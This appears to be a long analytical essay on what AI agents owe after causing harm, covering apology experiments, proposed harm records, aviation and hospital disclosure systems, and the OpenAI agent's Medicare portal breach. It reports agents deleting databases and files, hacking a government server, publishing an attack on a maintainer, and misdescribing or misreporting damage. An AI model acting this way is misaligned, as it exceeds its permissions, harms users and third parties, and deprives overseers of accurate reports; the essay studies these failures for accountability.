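In the last 480 records, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other player's penalty points. No agent offered any points unless it had defected. After exploiting a partner, all four models apologised in every trial, but they differed in how often they paid and in what happened next:

| Model | Trials with compensation | Average points | Payer then cooperated | Partner then cooperated |
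|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

Gemini's trials offer the best hint that compensation matters to the victim. Gemini cooperated after every apology, with or without compensation. Its partner cooperated in all eight trials where Gemini had taken on some of the penalty, but in only four of the 22 where it hadn't. In one of those 22, Gemini said it couldn't take on extra points now but was fully committed to cooperating. Gemini then cooperated, but its partner defected.

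With Claude, by contrast, mutual cooperation was more common after an apology alone. Both players cooperated in nine of the 16 trials where Claude only apologised and in three of the 14 where it gave points. Mistral gave points every time, but its partner almost always defected. Mistral was also the only model to offer anything after both players had defected. It offered an average of 2 points, and both players defected again in 70% of those trials.

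None of the average payments came close to full repair. The victim started with 10 penalty points, and the average payments of 3.5 to 5 reduced this to between 5 and 6.5. If both players had cooperated, it would have had 2 in two of the three versions of the game. The payments also changed only the numbers the agents read before their next move, and the experiment ended after that move. An agent's willingness to give up points under these conditions is weak evidence of whether it would spend its company's money on a refund.

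Ufeoshi and colleagues stress that these are associations. The agents chose when to apologise and pay, so whatever led Claude to apologise may also have led it to cooperate. Each model faced only itself, so Gemini's forgiving partner was also Gemini. Each agent had at most one earlier round to read and one later move to make, so the study can't show whether any model would keep a promise over a longer period. All four models also already have successors. But the models differed enough that a user shouldn't infer an agent's next action from the quality of its apology.

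### Three apologies and what followed

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself. It listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it should have asked first or found a solution that didn't destroy anything. This reply does well on several of Smith's features, since it gets the facts right, takes responsibility and names the principles involved. But the words Mallett quotes include no regret and no promises, and the agent wrote them only because Crane had asked.

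The outage lasted 30 hours, and the company recovered its data two days later. Mallett reports no change to the agent. Crane blamed a whole industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards, a problem that no apology from one agent could solve.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted a year of class notes and the syllabus he was using that term. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* quotes Claude as telling him, "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness."

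Claude's most useful message was a different one. According to IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude told Baude about the deletion before he had noticed it, named the missing files and said that it hadn't restored them. It then asked whether he could recover them through Dropbox or wanted it to try. He got everything back from Dropbox himself. The files returned because the message was prompt and specific and a backup existed, and they would have returned just the same if Claude had left out its carelessness. Neither report mentions any change that would make the next deletion less likely. (In September, Claude Code told Craig about his missing files without apologising at all, and an apology wouldn't have helped him find them.)

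The third case involved a person's reputation. In February 2026, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python charting library, who had rejected its code. The agent later apologised. That may have meant something to him, but people who had read only the attack would still have had a low opinion of him. Repairing that would have required correcting the post where those readers would see it. The agent would also have needed a lasting rule against doing the same to the next maintainer who rejected its work, which an apology doesn't create.

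### Promising to change

An agent that writes "I won't do this again" can't keep that promise unless something outside its session changes, because the session may end a few minutes later. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails seems to have understood this, since it apologised and also saved a new rule to its memory, which gave the promise some chance of lasting.

An agent can keep a promise not to repeat a mistake even if only someone else remembers the mistake. If PocketOS removed its agent's permission to delete databases, the agent would keep a promise never to delete another one, even if it had no information about the first. An agent might also avoid repeating a mistake by luck, or because its developer had released a better model. In those cases the user benefits, but not because of the apology.

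An agent's apology would be more honest if it promised only what the agent had already arranged. Claude could have saved a list of the deleted files, added an instruction to work only on copies, and told Baude it had done so. Baude could have checked both steps, but he has no way to check "I will be more careful in future."

A promise of redress depends even more on a record, because blocking an action doesn't identify who is still waiting for money. Suppose the booking agent sends Leila a sincere-sounding apology in May and promises her £300 by Friday. The session ends, and nobody saves the promise. On Saturday the company still owes her the £300 for the hotel room, and it has also broken its promise to pay by Friday.

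## What should a record of unresolved harms contain, and who controls it?

A harm record is a stored entry stating what harm an agent caused, to whom, and what remains to be done. If the travel company's agent had saved its promise to Leila, it could have found in a Saturday session that the payment to her was late. A note such as "Leila upset about her room, be more careful" wouldn't have been enough, because a record useful to Leila has to state what she is owed and who must pay it. Someone besides the agent also has to be able to check the record.

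### An illustrative entry

The design here is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it. It has eight fields. Just after the September deletion, Craig's entry might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. About 48,218 were in the live project. Git's stored file contents are gone too. |
| Affected party | Craig. Other people who rely on the project: unknown. |
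| Causal role | The agent wrote the script and ran it. The script followed 614 junctions out of the test copy. |
| Fault | Undecided. Craig had told the agent to leave the originals alone. He had no current remote copy. |
| What is owed | A list of the missing files, an attempt to recover them, and help with rebuilding the rest. |
| Who must act | The agent, with Craig's approval for each recovery step. Anyone else's share: undecided. |
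| Status | Open. |
| Evidence | The script's log, the session transcript, Git's surviving list of file names, and Craig's own reconstruction. |

The entry separates causal role from fault because an agent can often report what it did long before anyone has decided who was to blame. Most people on Reddit blamed Craig, but Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which limits the files its commands can reach, doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a Microsoft add-on for running Linux. People could argue about who was at fault for months, and the rest of the entry shouldn't have to wait until they agree.

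A harm can also occur without fault. In the hospital's entry for the patient who didn't get the last operating slot, the fault field would be "none", but the hospital might still owe her an explanation.

The evidence field shows how far to trust the other fields. The count of live files, for instance, is Craig's own calculation, so a later session should treat it as his claim until someone has checked it.

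### From opening to closing

The rest of Craig's story is invented. Suppose the software opens an entry whenever a single command deletes more than 1,000 files, even if the agent has noticed nothing wrong. The agent fills in the fields and shows them to Craig. It saves the entry on a different disk, because new data on the project's disk could overwrite deleted files that recovery software might still find.

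The next morning Craig starts a new session in the same project. The software adds a two-sentence warning to the context window that files are missing and that the agent must not write to that disk. The agent can open the full entry if it needs to. Sessions in Craig's other projects get neither the warning nor the entry.

Craig lets the agent search the Windows shadow copies, where it finds 41,000 of the files. The entry stays open because 7,218 are still missing. Of those, 7,000 are results, which the agent recalculates overnight by running Craig's programs. The last 218 are programs that Craig wrote by hand. The agent offers to reconstruct them from his notes, but he would rather do it himself and tells the agent to stop.

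The entry can now close with the status "Released by Craig. 218 files and the Git history never recovered." "Resolved" would suggest that he had got everything back. The lesson about junctions belongs in a separate file, so that it stays in use after the entry closes.

A threshold for deleted files would miss the supplier whose answer never came. To catch that, the software would need to store the promised date and open an entry if that date passed without an answer. Any automatic check will miss some harms, so the people affected also need a way to open an entry.

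### Who writes it and who checks it

It makes sense for the agent to write the first draft, since the events are still in its context window. But it may not have all the facts, for instance if a subagent deleted the folder. It may also misdescribe facts it does have, like the model that mistook the loss of spikelab's files for routine cleanup.

An agent's own explanation is also weak evidence of why something happened. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, because it sometimes reveals a false assumption or a plan to cheat. But they warn that this text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. Investigators also need the instructions the agent received, its commands, the replies from its tools, and the state of those tools before and after. In Craig's case, the software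 could copy the command and the file counts from the log and leave only the descriptions to the agent.

Letting an agent judge its own entries would be even riskier. An agent trained to finish tasks might close an entry before the harm is resolved, because closing it would be an easy way to finish a task. It could also accept obligations that don't exist.

A better arrangement would let the agent add to an entry but not delete from it. The affected person would get a copy and could correct it, and an employee of the operator would decide any dispute about fault. The travel company would still be judging what it owes Leila, so for larger sums, an insurer or a complaints body could hold a copy and hear appeals. Craig needs none of this for his lost files, because he is both the operator and the person harmed.

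### What existing tools already record

Logs already contain much of the evidence for such entries, but companies often keep them only briefly. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. Leila took about two months to ask for her money, so a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted by then.

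Even six months may be too short a time to keep logs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, considers attackers who compromise an agent a little at a time. Logs kept only for a six-month minimum could expire before anyone recognised the attack. The logging rules that the paper examines also don't specify what to record when an agent writes to its memory, uses a tool or delegates work. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a standard period and extending it when an investigation needs them, or from the start if an agent handles purchases or financial decisions. Opening a harm record could trigger that extension automatically, so that the evidence is kept for as long as the record.

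A commercial agent's memory features have a different weakness, because the user controls them. This works for Craig, who can edit or delete any of Claude Code's notes about his own files, but not for the supplier, because the user who broke the promise can delete the only note of it. The developer may have its own copy of the conversation, but as Ezell and colleagues point out, outsiders can't examine records that a developer keeps to itself.

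Someone outside the conversation may not know whose agent did the harm. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose agent IDs and identity binding to address this. An agent ID would be a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, with its own tools, memory and history. Identity binding would link that copy to a legal person, such as its user or a company, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The name needn't be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it to someone with a claim.

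*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of an agent that malfunctions and spams discussion forums. A forum can revoke the agent's access, but the agent can move on to the next forum, and a user who is running many agents may ignore the complaints.

A real case from 2026 was harder to trace. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an attack on its systems by an autonomous agent, while OpenAI noticed something odd in one of its own evaluations. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) reports that nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI, and that the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. The paper calls for a procedure by which a victim could submit evidence of an agent's behaviour and the vendor could trace it to a particular run, without agents having to announce their owners to everyone they dealt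 with.

That would tell the supplier whom to write to. It would also create a risk for users. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use leaked IDs to pick out valuable targets. Neither an ID nor a log shows whether anyone has repaired the harm, and public incident databases aren't meant to show this either. Ezell and colleagues describe one that sorts cases by factors such as industry, type of harm, and whether the system was still in development. A researcher could use it to count accidents, but Leila couldn't use it to find out whether her refund was on its way.

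### When an entry can close

Closing an entry is a moral judgment as well as an administrative one, because it implies that nobody has to do anything more. An entry is easiest to close when the harm has been fully undone. Chan and colleagues discuss rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, as when a bank voids a fraudulent payment. They note that some harms, such as a physical injury, can't be undone and may call for compensation instead. Many harms can be only partly undone. The company can give Leila her £300, but it can't give back the evening she spent looking for another room.

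Rollbacks also create moral hazard, because developers and users have less reason to prevent damage that someone else will undo. The operator should therefore still count closed entries when it reviews how often its agent goes wrong.

**Acceptance and forgiveness.** Suppose Leila replies to an apology with "Thank you, I appreciate that." She has accepted the apology, but she hasn't given up the money she is owed. *Reparative justice and the victim's burden* (Hay, 2024) draws this distinction, building on work by the philosopher Cécile Fabre. Accepting an apology means believing it is genuine, saying so, and treating the wrongdoer accordingly, while forgiving also means waiving whatever the wrongdoer still owes. An agent that receives Leila's reply should therefore ask whether she still expects the money before it closes the entry.

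Fabre thinks victims have a duty to accept a sincere apology, though other considerations can outweigh it. Hay disagrees because listening to an apology can make a victim relive the harm, and nobody can know beforehand how badly. Losing a hotel room is unlikely to be traumatic, but his argument still counts against an agent that keeps writing to Leila until she agrees to close her entry. The agent should make the offer, tell her how to claim, and let her ignore it, but it would still owe her if she didn't reply.

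Hay also argues that a wrong harms people beyond its immediate victim, because it threatens everyone the wrongdoer might treat the same way. The fault in the cancellation process therefore needs its own entry, since Leila can waive her £300 but not other customers' interest in keeping their rooms.

*Forgetting to Un-Forgive* (Jones and Tierney, 2023) describes two common accounts of what forgiveness changes. In one, the victim's resentment goes away or greatly diminishes. In the other, the victim changes the relationship, for example by releasing the offender from an obligation. Only a release matters to the record, because Leila might stay furious and still tell the company to keep its money, or she might feel no anger and still want to be paid.

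Forgetting a harm neither forgives it nor settles what is owed. Most philosophers hold that someone who forgives still judges that the act was wrong and that the other person did it. Leila hasn't forgiven anyone if the memory software deletes her entry because nobody has opened it lately, and the company still owes the refund even if she forgets about it.

People can also take forgiveness back. Building on work by Monique Wonderly, Jones and Tierney imagine a doctoral student, Emma, whose classmate Olivia makes cruel comments on her draft. Olivia apologises and Emma forgives her. Later Emma overhears Olivia planning to do it again, so that Emma will doubt herself when they compete for jobs. Emma now has good reason to withdraw her forgiveness. Similarly, a company might persuade Leila to drop her claim by falsely telling her that it had fixed the fault. Her entry would then have to be reopened,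 which is possible only if closing it didn't erase it.

In another version, Olivia stays sorry, but Emma can't stop thinking about the comments and considers leaving her degree. Jones and Tierney argue that Emma may have good reason to try to forget them, and that forgetting on purpose can be a way of un-forgiving. Calling this un-forgiving seems strange to me, since Emma holds nothing new against Olivia. But the example shows that a victim may not want to hear any more about a harm. An agent that told Leila it regretted what happened in March every time she booked a room would be putting its record ahead of her interests.

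**Time limits.** A date for reviewing each entry would be safer than a fixed deadline for closing it. A deadline would give everyone some certainty about when a matter is over, and it would clear out old entries, which take up space and become harder to resolve as evidence disappears and people move house. But it would favour the party that controls the record, because a company could wait it out, and a victim who doesn't know that an agent caused the loss can't claim in time. If the company had tried several times to reach Leila and failed, it could stop trying, mark the entry "unclaimed", and pay her if she turned up later.

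An apology can close a matter that should have stayed open. In *Consigning Injustice to History with Political Apologies*, Archer and Matheson (2025) argue that political apologies often do wrong by acknowledging that an injustice took place but denying that it has any relevance now. They think this is sometimes justified, but not while the injustice's "moral residue" remains, a phrase that seems to include what is still owed as well as how people feel. They recommend treating a political apology as an act of atonement instead.

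*Consigning to History* (Archer, 2024) shows that even a sympathetic account can make the group it describes less visible. When the French appliance maker Moulinex collapsed in 2001, four large factories closed and more than 3,000 people in Lower Normandy lost their jobs. Documentaries, a novel and a rap song commemorated the closures. Yet the historian Jackie Clarke found that such works tended to treat industrial workers as part of France's past, when roughly a fifth of the workforce was still in industry.

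A missing refund is trivial beside these cases, but a record could repeat the same mistake. An entry marked "Acknowledged, full apology sent" looks finished, so a busy employee would skip it. The entry's history should therefore include the apology, but an apology should never be a reason to close the entry.

*Settler state apologies and the elusiveness of forgiveness* describes Prime Minister Kevin Rudd's 2008 apology to Australia's Stolen Generations as a "purification ritual that does not purify." The Stolen Generations were Indigenous children whom the authorities had taken from their families. The article draws on Michel Foucault to compare political apologies to confession, which in his account can absolve someone who tells the whole truth to a separate authority. A company meets neither condition if it writes a partial account of what its agent did and then closes the entry on its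 own approval.

If the patient who missed the last operating slot has died, the harm stays unresolved because her loss can't be repaired and she can't forgive anyone. Whether someone should still remember her case depends partly on where duties to remember come from. Avishai Margalit's *The Ethics of Memory* (2002) discusses an army officer who couldn't recall the name of a soldier killed under his command, and the outrage that followed. Margalit thinks such duties come mainly from close relationships, such as those between family, friends or members of a community, and that strangers have few of them except after an atrocity. Jeffrey Blustein's *The Moral Demands of Memory* (2008) puts more weight on taking responsibility for one's own past.

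On Margalit's view, the scheduling agent has little reason to remember the patient, since it had no relationship with her beyond one line in a list. On Blustein's view, the hospital does have a reason, because it made the choice. The entry could then be marked "No further repair possible" and moved from the list of open tasks to an archive. The agent would not have to load it every morning, and the hospital could still answer her family's questions.

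### Privacy and erasure

An entry about Leila contains her name, her travel plans, a complaint and perhaps the reason she needed the room. She may not want a company to keep all that, even for her benefit. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have organisations erase data about them in many circumstances, with exceptions that include data someone needs to make or defend a legal claim.

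The company can reduce the problem by storing less. The agent's memory needs only a case number, the amount and the date, while Leila's name stays in the customer database. For reports sent outside the company, Ezell and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details from the logs and giving investigators fuller versions when they need them.

If Leila asks the company to erase everything, it should first tell her that it owes her £300 and offer to pay. Otherwise the company could escape the debt by granting her privacy request. Once she has accepted or declined the money, the company has little reason to keep her name.

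A harder conflict arises when a user wants to delete a note about a late answer to a supplier, but the supplier may need the note kept. Users should control what an agent remembers about them, but I don't think that should include the only evidence of what they owe somebody else. An operator could keep a minimal copy that the user can see but can't delete until the matter is closed.

### False entries and excessive guilt

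Some entries will be false. A customer might invent a cancelled room, or someone might plant text in an agent's memory to make it believe it owes them something. Chan and colleagues expect that agents will make this worse, because they can write convincing reports in large numbers. An attacker could flood a reporting system to distract regulators from a real incident.

The record can label a report as an allegation until independent evidence supports it. It should show who wrote each part, and an allegation should lead only to an inquiry. Chan and colleagues suggest that identity binding could also discourage spurious reports. But it would be unfair to make Leila prove what happened inside the company's software. The company should investigate, because it has the logs.

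An accurate entry can also cause problems. An agent that reads about every folder it has wrongly deleted may refuse to delete any, and people may learn to use an old harm as leverage. For example, Craig could tell his agent that it owes him for September and should skip the confirmation step. An entry should give the agent a task, but no new permissions and no exemption from checks. Loading entries only where they are relevant and closing them when they are finished would limit the excess caution, though studies of agents' memory can't yet show how much would remain.

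### Fear of the courtroom, and the example of aviation

Operators have a more practical worry, that a list of everything their agents have broken would help anyone suing them. Aviation faced a similar problem with pilots, who were unlikely to report their own mistakes if they could lose their licences as a result.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System after a 1974 airline crash. The investigation showed how little information people in aviation were sharing, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The system takes voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. The regulator, the FAA, pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it, so reports don't go straight to the body that punishes pilots. An analyst removes anything that could identify the person reporting. The system has received over 2.3 million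 reports and now gets more than 10,000 in a typical month, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*.

In return for reporting, pilots can also have a penalty waived if the FAA later finds that they broke a rule, provided they sent the report within ten days of the violation or of when they should have become aware of it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, which is for drones, adds that the violation must have been inadvertent and that they must have no other violation in the previous five years. AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to get this waiver. That doesn't necessarily make the reports less useful, though NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA doesn't verify them.

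Some evidence suggests that people report more fully when they are protected from punishment. In a 2026 review of a similar programme, the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) reports that crews are more willing to disclose their own errors because nobody will use the reports for enforcement. But ACSF offers this as an explanation without a comparison to support it, and it concedes that the data can't yet show how much the actual risk has changed. The Swiss aviation office, FOCA, processed 14,972 incident reports in 2025 and attributes the rise in reports since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture. Likewise, an operator whose agents have many entries may be more honest than its competitors, and if a regulator punished it for the number of entries, the others would learn to record less.

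However, this protection doesn't apply when someone has been seriously hurt. Reports of accidents and crimes get neither confidentiality nor a waiver, and under the FAA's procedures NASA passes them to the authorities with names attached. A report with the names removed also couldn't be used to repay a victim. Aviation's example therefore supports protecting people from punishment when they report mistakes others can learn from, but it doesn't excuse operators who hide unresolved harms from the victims.

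An operator could keep the harm record separate from a report about scripts and junctions. It could send the report to a shared database without naming Craig or itself, and regulators could agree not to penalise it for doing so. The harm record would stay with the operator and the victim, and a court could ask for it.

That would still worry the operator's lawyers, but the record adds less legal risk than they might think, because the logs already show what the agent did. A field that reads "Fault: undecided" is also much less damaging than a message like the one Claude sent William Baude, in which Claude blamed its own carelessness before anyone had investigated.

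Still, the fear has some basis. If victims can't see the logs on their own, a company that keeps no record may pay out less than one that keeps an honest record and shows it to them. Chan and colleagues think confidential reporting would make companies less reluctant to share what went wrong, but that holding them accountable will probably take some government intervention.

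## Who should repair the harm, and how far may the agent go on its own?

In September 2026 the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites almost three months earlier. Nobody was hurt, and the agent read little that was secret. The case is still useful for working out who should do what after an agent causes harm, because a minister later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it.

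### The Medicare portal

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI was training and testing internally, without all the safeguards of its public products. According to OpenAI's description, reproduced in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics, but it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website with spending figures for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and found a way to make the server run commands without an account or password. It read internal files and created a small test file. This happened on 18 June US time, early on 19 June in Australia. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI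 apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), this is the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

OpenAI noticed the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face in July led it to review earlier training and test runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next from the released documents. OpenAI's security team had written up the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon, but the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to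 inform the government.

Four days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response to it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised again on 6 October at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, Kwon said staff chose the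 address because they had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical people.

The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records, and the deputy prime minister said the information it did see was not particularly sensitive. But officials had to investigate, close a website that many researchers used, and move its data somewhere safer. The first account they received also needed correcting. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but OpenAI's statement less than three weeks later listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. Early notices will often contain mistakes like this, so whoever sends one has to follow it up.

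### What the agent's own record would have changed

OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach. The company took up to 54 of those days to document what had happened, and for the other 29 it had a written account while Services Australia still didn't know about the breach.

A harm record could have shortened the 54 days considerably. If the software around the agent had opened an entry as soon as the agent ran a command on somebody else's server, someone at OpenAI could have read it that morning and seen the server's name, the commands and a mention of the test file. The software would have to open the entry automatically, because an agent that breaks into a server to finish its research may well describe the break-in as progress.

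Without such entries, OpenAI had to search for incidents afterwards. Information Age reports that by October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over US$500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data. Entries made at the time would have given that review a starting point, but OpenAI would still have had to search.

A record kept by the agent could not have shortened the 29 days, because the company already had its own record by then. People at OpenAI had to decide to tell the agency and find the right official. Only they could apologise for the company, restrict the networks its test models can reach, or commit money. *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* (Tilo, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered the affected agencies dedicated support, a taskforce with independent Australian experts, and credits from a $1 billion fund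 for cyber defence. The dedicated support addresses the harm most directly. The credits may be useful, but they also introduce the government to OpenAI's products.

The company also decided which incidents to disclose. It judged that the failed attempts on the Institute of Health and Welfare fell below its threshold, and told the institute about them only on 24 September, the day Albanese went public. An entry for each attempt would at least let an outsider check later whether the threshold was reasonable.

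Disclosure also needs somebody ready to receive it. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. But it also finds that the government's procedures were designed for malicious attacks and didn't work well for an incident like this one.

### Who can owe the repair

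Companies have tried to shift liability to the program. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. When he took his case to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and in 2024 ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

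In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave a more serious reason to doubt that the company is responsible. He argued that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so it would be unfair to blame them. Blaming the machine makes no sense either, so some harms may be nobody's responsibility. OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach fits this description fairly well. Nobody asked the agent to break in, and the company says it didn't intend this.

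However, a company can foresee a type of accident without foreseeing the details. OpenAI didn't need to predict an attack on an Australian health website to know that a model with internet access and reduced safeguards might access systems it shouldn't. Tony Burke, Australia's cybersecurity minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Officials have suggested a criminal offence based on this idea. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit it by developing a model that engages in harmful conduct and failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

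Some philosophers accept that there can be a responsibility gap but think people can choose to fill it. In a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior commander should agree beforehand to answer for whatever the weapon does. Critics can reply that nobody becomes guilty of an unforeseeable act by volunteering for the blame, and that a company could pay somebody to be its scapegoat. These objections are much weaker when the question is who should put things right, because a person can take on a debt by agreeing to, and Leila is £300 short whether or not anyone is guilty.

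This is also why the rescuers in Thomson's example can owe money for the drug they were right to take. Matthias's gap concerns blame, and a company can owe repair without being to blame. The travel company profits from its booking agent, which is a good reason for the company to bear the loss even if no care could have prevented the mistake.

Cohen (2024), in *Rights and Duties of Apology*, argues that a company can also feel sorry, through its members. At a hearing of the US Congress in June 2024, Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, apologised to the families of people who had died in two crashes for the grief the company had caused. Boeing's rules authorised him to speak for it, so Cohen counts this as an apology by Boeing, and his apparent remorse as at least part of Boeing's remorse. No separate being has to have the feeling, because a full account of the company's remorse would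 be a long list of facts about what its people feel, given their jobs.

Cohen gives examples of other facts that could defeat the claim: Calhoun is secretly delighted by the deaths, most shareholders don't care about safety, or factory workers take bets on how many passengers will die. By the same reasoning, Kwon's apology was OpenAI's even though Altman stayed away, but it would be worth less if the staff who choose the safeguards for test models were indifferent to the breach.

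Several companies may each contribute to a harm without forming a group that could apologise for it. Cohen imagines someone who hires four musicians who don't know each other to play a string quartet at a friend's birthday. None of them turns up, and each apologises separately. He thinks there is no further wrong by "the quartet" left to resent, because the quartet never existed. If a travel company, a model's developer and a hotel's software supplier all contributed to Leila's cancelled room, each could likewise answer for its own part. But Leila might not get her £300 back if each firm waits for the others to pay. It would be simpler for the travel company, which took her booking, to pay the full amount and then recover the other firms' shares from them.

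### What usually follows

To find out what actually happens after AI causes harm, Xiao, Zou and colleagues, in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents involving AI and algorithms. They drew up ten types of response from 200 cases, then had GPT-4 Turbo look for each type in the whole collection:

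| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Legal action begun | 176 | 17% |
| Content removed or product recalled | 121 | 11% |
| Fines, charges or dismissals | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
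| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% |

About eight times as many incidents had a public statement as had compensation. The gap between apologies and compensation may be smaller, because the statements include denials. After a crash involving its driving system, for instance, Tesla released the vehicle's logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. The people harmed had little influence over the outcome. They appear mostly as complainants or plaintiffs, and companies or courts decided whether anyone got paid.

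These figures are approximate. In Xiao and colleagues' check, the model matched human coders on the type of response about 87% of the time, so the counts of rare types could be far off. The repository relies mostly on news reports, so it will miss many private refunds. Not every incident calls for money. Even if the true number of compensated cases were twice as high, they would still be a small minority.

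Paying people back may not be enough either. In the summer of 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades for exams cancelled because of the pandemic. Ofqual withdrew the results after protests, but Wong and Rieder (2025), in *When Algorithms Fail*, describe lasting effects on students and teachers in Bangladesh, where schools also prepare pupils for British exams. They conclude that neither scrapping a harmful system nor reversing its decisions fully deals with the harm.

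Drawing on the philosopher Margaret Walker, they propose a six-part process of moral repair. Those responsible, including whoever authorised the system, must be identified and answer for the harm. They must acknowledge what they did and address it, for example through compensation and apology. The community should reaffirm the standards that failed, restore people's confidence that others will respect those standards, and give them reason to hope that those in charge deserve trust. Finally, the process should try to reconnect the two sides, though this may be hard after a serious injury.

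An agent could help with the second of these by documenting the harm and proposing compensation. It can contribute little to the others, since a program's promise to be fair won't restore a student's lost faith in the exam system. The full process would be excessive for a late parcel, because the customer wants her refund and probably doesn't want to be reconnected with anyone.

### What hospitals learned from owning up

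Hospitals, like AI companies, feared that telling people about mistakes would bring more lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when its own review found that poor care had injured them. If it found the care reasonable, it explained why and was prepared to defend its staff in court.

In a 2010 paper in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared claims before and after the change. The average monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters, and the rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical claim took 0.95 years to settle, down from 1.36, and the hospital spent less on both compensation and lawyers. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. A later study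 compared four Massachusetts hospitals with others and found improvements in claims and legal costs at some of the four and worse trends at none.

AI companies can't assume the same result. David Studdert and colleagues warned in 2007 that disclosure might increase claims, since most patients injured by poor care never sue and many don't know that anyone made a mistake. Victims of an AI agent may know even less. Services Australia had no complaint against OpenAI until OpenAI wrote to it. The argument for telling such victims therefore has to rest on what the company owes them, not on whether telling them saves money.

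### What the agent may do without asking

An agent that has caused harm usually needs no further permission to stop, preserve the evidence, tell whoever it is working for, and propose a remedy. Each of these still needs care. An agent halfway through moving a database may do more damage by stopping at once than by finishing the current step. A proposal can also be wrong. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin and told him that it couldn't be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

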